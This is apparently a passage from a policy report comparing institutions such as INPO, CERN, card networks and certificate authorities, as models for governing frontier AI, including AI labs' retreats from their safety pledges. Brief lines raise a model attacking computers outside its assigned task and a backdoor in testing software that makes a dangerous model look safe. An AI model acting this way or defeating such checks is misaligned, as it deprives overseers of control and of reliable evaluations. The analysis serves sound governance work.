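Conflict slowed standards most for applications and data transport, where the technology was changing quickly. This is discouraging for AI, where laboratories would have strong reasons to argue over a safety test that one company's model passes and another's fails. Antitrust law also limits the deals they could make to settle the argument.

The IETF has not become faster at setting standards since then. McQuistin and colleagues (2021) found that the median time from first draft to publication, for all kinds of documents, rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. The IETF group writing a vocabulary for AI crawlers still had no consensus 19 months after it began.

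An AI standards body might act faster if its independent directors could break deadlocks. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* describes a committee that needs consensus as a contest over who can hold out longest. Letting a neutral person end the deadlock can produce better results than waiting or choosing at random, even if that person does not know which proposal is best.

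Bodies that do not need consensus are already much faster. FINRA can put a minor rule into effect as soon as it publishes the text, and the small group in charge of the Model Context Protocol votes on changes every two weeks. Hassabis's proposal to update tests every quarter would also roughly keep pace with new releases, provided the body settled its basic powers once, in advance.

### SEMATECH, Airbus, ITER and CERN

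Joint research can save money without producing more research. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH to catch up with Japanese competitors, and the US government contributed about $100 million a year, half the budget. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together but were reluctant to share their best ones with rivals. SEMATECH soon focused on improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers.

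The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies, and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. The members may have done the same research for less money because they stopped duplicating each other's work. But the subsidy was meant to increase research, and if sharing saved the members that much, they could have paid for SEMATECH themselves.

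Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on members' profits, investment or productivity. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan (1996) asked members about individual projects and concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways Irwin and Klenow's statistics did not capture. In the study by Link, Teece and Finan, managers who had backed a project had reason to rate it favorably. American chip makers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and the success of Intel's processors also contributed.

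SEMATECH took about five and a half years to reach its main technical goal of making circuits with 0.35-micron features on American equipment. That pace was acceptable for its industry, because chip makers then introduced a new generation of memory chips roughly every three years. AI laboratories could cooperate in the same limited way on testing tools and security, which they all need, while keeping their training methods private.

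Building one product is harder when each partner keeps its own tools. Airbus began as a consortium of national aircraft companies. It became a single company in 2001, but its factories kept working differently. Engineers in Germany and Spain designed parts of the A380, its largest airliner, with an older version of the design software than their French and British colleagues used. When wiring made in Hamburg reached Toulouse for assembly, some of it was too short. The aircraft has about 530 kilometers of wire, and workers had to redo much of it by hand.

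Airbus delivered the first A380 in October 2007, more than a year and a half late, and its parent company expected the delays to cost €4.8 billion in profits by 2010. The national factories used different software, which reflected a wider management problem, since no manager had made them adopt the same system. But a single company can also deliver late. Boeing designed the 787 and relied on suppliers around the world to build it, and the plane was more than three years late.

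ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international reactor to President Reagan in 1985. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006, after a long dispute over whether to put it in France or Japan. They originally planned to start the machine in 2016. Under the schedule ITER presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034.

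ITER's members supply most of its parts themselves instead of giving cash, because each wants its own industry to get the work and learn from it. South Korea and Europe, for example, split the nine sections of the main reactor vessel. The edges of some sections did not line up well enough to weld, and repairs took years. The pandemic and the difficulty of building a machine of this kind for the first time also caused delays, so ITER's structure does not explain all of them.

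CERN did better with a simpler arrangement, in which members paid mainly in cash according to their national income, and one laboratory hired the staff and bought the parts. Designers started work under a provisional agreement in 1952, before twelve European countries signed the founding convention in 1953 and later ratified it. CERN completed its Proton Synchrotron, for a time the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in November 1959. Later projects took longer. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it in September 2008, but nine days later an electrical fault shut it down for more than a year.

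Contributions in kind can work, since universities in many countries built the collider's detectors that way. But someone must have the authority to enforce common specifications, and CERN's central staff could do this. A joint AI project should therefore collect money and let one team buy the chips. If members instead contributed different chips, software and data centers, the team would have to make them work together before it could train anything.

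MacAskill's plan to hire an existing AI company would avoid much of this work. Companies can build quickly when one person makes the decisions. According to xAI, its first Colossus data center, with 100,000 chips, took 122 days to build. A consortium that created a new laboratory would first need its own treaty, buildings and staff, while its competitors kept releasing models.

### Durations and release intervals

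The last column divides each duration by 70 days, the typical interval between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

| Speed | Case | Duration | Release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Valkey, the copy of Redis | About a week | 0.1 |
| Founding | Visa, from the first committees to the new corporation | 20 months | 9 |
| Founding | Intelsat, from the American law to the first agreements | 2 years | 10 |
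| Founding | ITER, from proposal to agreement | 21 years | 110 |
| Rule-making | Major FINRA rule | A few months | 1 to 2 |
| Rule-making | IETF vocabulary for AI crawlers | 19 months, unfinished | At least 8 |
| Rule-making | IETF standard, 1993–2003 average | 774 days | 11 |
| Rule-making | IETF document, 2020 median | 1,170 days | 17 |
| Delivery | Pluralis-8B training run | 40 days | 0.6 |
| Delivery | xAI's first Colossus data center | 122 days | 1.7 |
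| Delivery | Intelsat's global coverage | 5 years | 26 |
| Delivery | SEMATECH's 0.35-micron circuits | 5.5 years | 29 |
| Delivery | CERN's Proton Synchrotron, from the convention | 6.4 years | 33 |
| Delivery | Airbus A380, from launch to first delivery | 6.8 years | 36 |
| Delivery | Boeing 787, from launch to first delivery | 7.4 years | 39 |
| Delivery | Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 13.7 years | 72 |
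| Delivery | ITER, from agreement to planned research | 28 years | 146 |

The ratio is an estimate of how many new flagship models one leading company would release while an institution was still working. An AI safety rule that took as long as an average IETF standard would arrive eleven releases after work on it began. The ratios depend heavily on which release interval is used. They would all be almost six times smaller if the interval were the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6, though the rule would still arrive two generations late.

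The ratio cannot show how long an AI version of each institution would take. An accelerator or an airliner is physically harder to build than a data center. Companies also work on several models at once, so each model takes longer to develop than the 70 days between releases. A high ratio also doesn't mean that a rule is useless. A law that requires outside tests for every future model can take two years to pass and still apply to the models released afterwards, but one that names a particular test may be obsolete before it takes effect.

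Pluralis-8B's low ratio is similarly misleading because decentralized runs use only about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier training. A network may deliver a small model quickly and still be unable to deliver one that competes with the leading companies' models.

Of the times in the table, founding times vary the most. The programmers who copied Redis already had the code and needed no one's permission, while ITER's partners first had to settle a dispute over its site. Intelsat's founders reduced delay by inviting few members and postponing difficult questions. An AI project could do the same, but its members would have to agree on who controls the model's weights before anyone trained a model valuable enough to take.

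### When delay is the purpose

If a company wants to release a dangerous model or use it to build a stronger one, an institution that can make the company wait may do more for safety than one that can quickly build a competitor. The delay gives evaluators time to test the model and other people time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could exploit.

A slow body gives this protection when a company needs its approval before releasing a model, but not when the company may go ahead until someone objects. ICANN's repeated delays held up the sale of the .org registry for more than five months, which gave California's attorney general time to intervene. The IETF is also slow, but AI companies can keep collecting text while its working group argues about how publishers can refuse.

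General slowness also delays useful work. A committee that takes two years to approve a dangerous model may take just as long to update a faulty safety test. A body that works quickly and can order a delay is better than one that causes delays because it cannot decide. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a deliberate delay of about one release interval, so it would force a company to skip roughly one release cycle before using a much stronger model in its research.

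The main limit on any delay is that outsiders may catch up. Suppose a joint project's nearest outside competitor is *L* months behind, measured by how long the project took to make the same progress. If the outsider now advances *a* times as fast as the project did then, it will draw level after

*L* ÷ *a* months

A project with an eight-month lead could pause for eight months before an outsider caught up, if the outsider moved at the project's earlier pace. An outsider moving twice as fast would catch up in four months, and METR estimates that Anthropic now moves twice as fast as it once did. If the outsider stole the project's weights, the lead could disappear at once. Delay is therefore most valuable in designs that bind nearly everyone, such as a compulsory national regulator combined with an agreement with China, or a joint project whose members can enforce a ban on rivals.

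A project with no power over outsiders faces a harder choice, because pausing might let a less careful developer reach a dangerous capability first, while continuing might mean reaching it first without knowing how to control it. If the project cannot make its own model safe, being ahead gives little protection, and it would do better to use its lead for safety work than to get further ahead.

### Emergency powers

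Even a body that should take its time over most decisions may have to stop a model within hours. The usual solution is to let a few people act and require a larger group to review what they did.

In Visa's American network, a single executive vice president could restrict a bank whose card program was unsafe, but expelling the bank took two-thirds of the board. A Visa-style AI network could let one official tell cloud companies to stop running a model, and its board could then decide what to do about the laboratory. Because of the court ruling on FINRA's expulsions, a private body with legal powers like FINRA's might need a public official to give the order.

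Governments already have some of this power over separate companies. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers. The department lifted its restrictions 18 days later. This was fast enough for an emergency, but no larger body had to confirm the order, and the customers who lost access had no say. An emergency order should expire after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless a court or an independent board extends it.

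A joint project could make a training run easier to stop than to restart. Its charter might let any two of nine founding members suspend a run for 30 days and require six to end the suspension early. Requiring two members rather than one would reduce the risk of pointless stoppages. If each member had an independent 5% chance of demanding an unjustified pause in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 37%, while the chance that two or more would is about 7%. Two members who wanted to obstruct the project could still use the rule repeatedly, so the charter should limit how often they may do so.

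Institutions can make some decisions in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, without waiting for a committee to meet. An AI network could agree on similar triggers, such as evidence that someone has stolen a model's weights or that the model is attacking computers outside its assigned task. The network could then stop serving the model automatically and investigate afterwards. Such triggers work only for dangers that members can describe in advance and detect.

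Standards bodies and open-source foundations can do less in an emergency. A few maintainers can fix a security flaw in private and publish the code, but they cannot make users install it. In permissionless networks, rapid action depends on persuading whoever has the most power. In March 2013 a software update accidentally split Bitcoin into two conflicting records of payments. Developers restored a single record within hours by persuading the operators of large mining pools, which combined many people's computers, to return to the older software. Persuading thousands of independent miners would probably have taken much longer.

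## Which designs keep safety rules enforced

A body can make good rules quickly and still fail if its members ignore them once compliance becomes burdensome. AI companies have already faced this problem with rules they wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with that ability.

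### Companies' own safety commitments

According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. The record supports this claim for Anthropic and, until August 2026, for OpenAI, but the evidence against Google is weaker.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

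Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it either has a clear lead over every competitor or has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise doesn't cover a race with a careless rival close behind, when Anthropic would lose the most by waiting. In such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

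Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed before the trials ended. The US government had also done little about AI safety, and a single company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, such as protection against the best state hackers.

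Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. This is fair, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes inconvenient.

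Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and in some cases outside experts must review those reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers.

Until April 2025, OpenAI's rules said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised rules, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model with safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. If two companies each keep a rule only as long as the other does, a lapse by one can release both from the rule.

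In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cyberattack abilities. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability.

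Google updated the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 the same month and relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, although the new Deep Think scored 84.6% on one reasoning test and Gemini 3 Pro only 31.1%. Google later said it had run additional safety tests. Gallagher suspects from the dates and scores that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later. xAI is a clearer case. It set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test, and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

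In August 2026, however, OpenAI followed one of its own safety rules even though that meant pausing some training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rules committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)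 confirmed the "critical" rating and required stronger safeguards before release.

OpenAI's pause was short, and the company was rewriting the rules at the same time, but it is the best evidence so far that a leading company will give up time to keep a safety commitment. Anthropic decided that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No outside authority could make either company adopt the other's approach.

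The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Several reviewers share the institute's views, and the French company Mistral objected that the grading penalizes open models. But the finding about Anthropic matches the company's own documents.

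State laws have not solved the problem. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets each developer write its own. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, less demanding document to satisfy the law, so its more detailed commitments remained voluntary. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the best-studied case of an industry writing safety rules without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 by requiring its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. The practices covered pollution, accidents and worker safety, but did not specify how much a company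 had to cut its emissions. Companies graded their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but had never done so when the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in 2000.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with nonmembers by the emissions their factories had to report to the government. Their data cover 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

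They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. If a facility released *e* pounds of chemical *c*, its total was

*E* = Σ *w*(*c*) × *e*(*c*)

The weight *w* is 1 divided by the smallest accidental release, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

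Large factories naturally emit more, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated, for each sector and year, how much a facility with *s* employees would normally emit:

*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

The difference *E* − *E*\*, put on a common scale, shows whether a facility was cleaner or dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each company and measured how the average changed from year to year.

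Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to the program. In the main analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than nonmembers, but this gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that joining did not make companies reduce pollution faster. The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but nonmembers accounted for the acceleration in that decline after 1990.

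King and Lenox think companies could use membership to look responsible without acting responsibly, because outsiders had trouble telling good members from bad ones and the association did not punish the bad ones. They also point out that the program protected the industry's reputation, whereas fishers who limit their catch protect the fish they live on. An industry, including the AI industry, can repair its reputation by changing what people believe without changing how it operates.

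Members might have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. The program also covered more than emissions, and members seem to have had fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001, although estimates of the reduction range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year. Companies may have taken accidents more seriously because an explosion destroys their own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

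The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs often use third parties to check compliance, and that his research helped improve this one. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* later compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

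A likely reason is that auditors can confirm that a company has a pollution program without requiring it to pollute less. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, so it would need standards that specify results, such as how often a model's safeguards may fail. The chemical industry now reports record employee safety among Responsible Care members (BIC Magazine, *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year*), but a comparison with nonmembers would be more informative.

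### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Advocates of industry oversight often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the process:

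1. INPO and the industry write performance objectives, which often exceed federal requirements.
2. A team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities inspects a plant.
3. The team gives the plant a numerical rating and discusses the results with the utility's chief executive.
4. The utility corrects the problems, and INPO checks that it has.
5. If the utility doesn't respond, INPO goes to its chief executive again, then to its board. As a last resort it can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never needed to do.

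At private meetings, INPO has also told the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. An executive with a bad rating then has to face peers who know that an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to these ratings and to the involvement of chief executives.

A bad rating can also be expensive. INPO gives its reports to the utilities' joint insurance company, and a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at any plant in the country costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The commentator Devanney argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers and gave them a strong reason to accept INPO's inspections. But the law also caps the industry's total liability, so the victims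 of a very large accident could depend on Congress for further compensation.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public agency that can shut down a plant. In March 1987, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The following January, INPO told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. The NRC's order gave INPO's criticism much more force.

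Some member utilities challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven.

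It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no nonmembers to compare with. The NRC also tightened its supervision after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and the sale of plants to larger companies with a 10% improvement in operating performance. INPO's own Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

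Many of these improvements also made money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding six a year would save a plant about $60 million. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether utilities obey rules that only cost them money.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a better guide to that. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks near the top of the reactor, but it let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel and left only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the delay. INPO had not prevented the problem either, but it afterwards sent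 every American plant recommendations based on the case and checked that each plant had followed them.

INPO now has to persuade new companies to join. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some thought it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. AI has a similar problem, because a new laboratory has less reputation to lose than an established one and may see inspections mainly as a burden. A public agency should be especially careful about relying on a private inspector if the newest companies have not joined its program.

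After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, officials considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). King and Lenox think INPO worked because the NRC could punish companies that ignored it.

### Payment card security

Card networks have made companies pay for their own carelessness by setting a detailed security standard and by changing who bears the loss from fraud. Changing who bears the loss has worked better.

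In 2004 the major card networks agreed on a common standard for protecting card data. Shops and payment companies have to show each year that they comply, and the networks can fine the banks of those that do not. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, found that 55% of the organizations it checked in 2016 fully met the standard, but only 28% did in 2019. Most of these organizations had passed an earlier assessment, and many had evidently let their compliance lapse since.

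Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee security. The retailer Target received a certificate of compliance in September 2013. Within about two months, thieves had broken in and begun stealing data on 40 million cards. Target later agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards.

The second approach concerned counterfeit cards. Thieves could easily copy a magnetic stripe but not a chip. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in an American shop. The networks then moved that loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop's bank became liable and usually passed the loss on to the shop.

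This let each shop decide whether the upgrade was worthwhile. If a shop expected to lose $300 a year to counterfeits, a $500 terminal would pay for itself in 20 months. A shop that sold little worth stealing could wait. The networks could see from their payment records whether each side had used a chip, so they did not need to inspect anyone.

Sheedy told the Senate in 2024 that the share of merchants accepting chips had risen from 50% to 94% in five years, while the rate of counterfeit fraud in shops had fallen by 83%. These are Visa's own figures, which it presented while opposing a bill that would have increased competition between card networks. The Federal Reserve's figures also show a decline in shops, but not in total fraud. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion as thieves moved to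 purchases, such as those online, where a chip gave no protection.

The Visa-style AI network would apply a similar rule to cloud companies that ran a model without checking its test results. The rule would work best for frequent harms of limited size, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, and less well for a catastrophe. Misuse might also move from models covered by the rule to models anyone can download.

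### How browsers exclude certificate authorities

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A dishonest or careless authority could let criminals impersonate any site, so browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. If Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft remove an authority, almost no one's browser will accept its certificates, and websites will have little reason to buy them.

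The browser makers have used this power. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used the certificate to spy on people in Iran. The major browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the certificate's discovery, and the company went bankrupt the same month.

Symantec was much larger. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own web addresses without permission, and more improper certificates came to light in January 2017. Google estimated that Symantec had failed to validate at least 30,000 certificates properly, while Symantec admitted to 127. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates, which gave websites time to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, and Chrome stopped accepting the last of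 the old certificates in October 2018.

In 2024, Entrust was slow to cancel more than 20,000 faulty certificates because doing so would inconvenience its customers. It had also broken earlier promises to improve. Although no hack was involved, Google announced that June that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust but accept existing ones until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following January.

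Public records made this enforcement possible. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to list all new certificates in public logs, so anyone can look for mistakes, and Mozilla discusses violations in an open forum. INPO, by contrast, keeps its reports confidential so that utilities will speak frankly. An AI body could combine the two approaches by publishing test results and penalties while protecting what employees tell inspectors.

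Enforcement is also easier because certificates from different authorities are nearly interchangeable, so a bank that loses one supplier can switch to another the same day. If a cloud company stopped running the best AI model, some customers would have no equally good substitute and would press the company to restore it. A small group of gatekeepers also has power of its own. Google runs a certificate authority as well as the most popular browser, so it has sometimes judged its own competitors. It would have the same conflict of interest if it enforced rules on rival laboratories through its cloud business.

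### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Anyone may inspect open-source software, but this does not ensure that someone will. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web traffic, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed from 2012 until researchers revealed it in April 2014. Heartbleed let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and affected about 17% of secure web servers. Large companies depended on OpenSSL, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

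That month the Linux Foundation started a fund for neglected software. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and ten other companies pledged $3.9 million over three years, which allowed OpenSSL to hire two full-time developers. The companies could easily have paid this earlier, but each could rely on the others to maintain the program. The Open Source Security Foundation took over the fund's work in 2020.

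More money might not have stopped the attack on xz, a file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz in 2021. The program's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working alone and had mentioned poor mental health. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker take over certain servers.

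Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March because logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that businesses use. Some of the malicious code appeared only in the packages that Jia Tan prepared for download, so reading the public source repository would not have revealed the whole attack.

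Some Linux distributors have since begun building software directly from the repository. The Open Source Security Foundation warned other projects about similar takeover attempts, and governments and companies have put more money into maintenance. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires organizations that support open-source software for commercial use to have a security policy and report serious problems. These reforms should make attacks harder, though a patient attacker can still earn a maintainer's trust.

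Any AI body that relies on shared testing software faces risks like those exposed by Heartbleed and xz. A backdoor in such software could make a dangerous model appear safe in every laboratory that uses it. The body should pay several people to maintain the software and require two of them to approve each release.

### Four conditions for enforcement

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

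*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects a violation, *L* is what the company would then lose, and *c* is the cost of following the rule. California's fine adds at most $1 million to *L*, so it would not be enough to enforce a rule that costs $10 million to follow, even if inspectors caught every violation. Losses from lawsuits, departing customers or a damaged reputation would have to make up the difference.

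Enforcement in the cases above depended on four conditions. Others had to be able to see a violation, which raises *p*. Someone had to be willing and able to exclude the violator, which raises *L*. It helped if members shared the losses from one another's failures, because that gave them a reason to watch one another. A public authority or another outsider had to keep the rule in place when members wanted to weaken it.

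INPO met all four conditions, although outsiders had to rely on the NRC to see most of its findings. Browser makers could see violations and exclude the violators, and violations could harm their own users. Responsible Care began with little more than a shared reputation.

| AI design | Can others see a violation? | Can anyone exclude the violator? | Do members share losses? | Is there outside backing? |
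|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate company under public regulation | Yes, if evaluators work inside it | Yes, if the law lets an agency block models | Only through the industry's reputation | Strong or weak, depending on the law |
| Joint project | Members can, if the host gives them full access | Not easily, if the violator hosts the computers | Yes, since all have invested in one project | Little, as no authority stands above the member states |
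| Member-owned network | Yes, through shared tests and incident reports | Yes, if cloud companies refuse to run its models | Yes, if they pay into a common fund | None, unless a law or large customers require membership |
| Industry body with powers like FINRA's | Yes, through its examiners | Yes, because membership is compulsory | Mainly through the industry's reputation | Strong, from a public supervisor |
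| Standards Authority as reported | Partly, through certified auditors | No, since a laboratory can leave | Only through the industry's reputation | None so far |
| Standards body | Only if adopters submit to certification | Only if customers or gatekeepers insist on the standard | No | Only if a law adopts the standard |
| Open-source foundation | In the code, but not in how people use it | It can remove a maintainer, but not a user | Partly, since all users suffer from a flaw in shared code | Some, in the European Union |
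| Decentralized training network | The protocol checks the work, but not the model's safety | It can withhold payment | Partly, through the price of its token | Little, if no one is in charge |

The compulsory industry body does best, but both it and strict public regulation would need laws that Congress has not passed. Members of a joint project have the advantage of sharing losses, but they could find it hard to see what the host was doing. The Dutch never told Urenco's joint commission about Khan. Excluding a company also comes too late if it has already published a model's weights, because no one can recall the copies.

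Shared losses are the easiest condition to add. Suppose five laboratories each agreed to pay $5 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The other four would then expose each laboratory to an expected loss of about $200 million a year (4 × 1% × $5 billion). That is more than twice INPO's 2007 budget, so the laboratories would have good reason to pay for strict inspections. But they would also have a reason to hide one another's mistakes if no one outside had noticed them, so the inspectors should report serious findings to a public agency.

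ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes what outside backing might look like. The proposal would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The government would set minimum safety standards and could not revise them in a way that left the public less protected. A company could therefore no longer drop a required safeguard because a rival had dropped it. Federal examiners would test the models and check whether each company followed its own rules. If private inspectors later took over part of this work, companies would pay them through a government fund, so that inspectors would depend less on the companies they judged. Officials could stop a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

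These rules would have made it much harder for xAI to exempt its coding model from a safety limit, if the federal standards included that limit. They would not cover Covenant-72B, whose training used about 1/200 of the threshold amount of computing, or a foreign laboratory that sold nothing in the United States. They would also depend heavily on the examiners, who might come under the kind of pressure that led the NRC to let Davis-Besse keep running.
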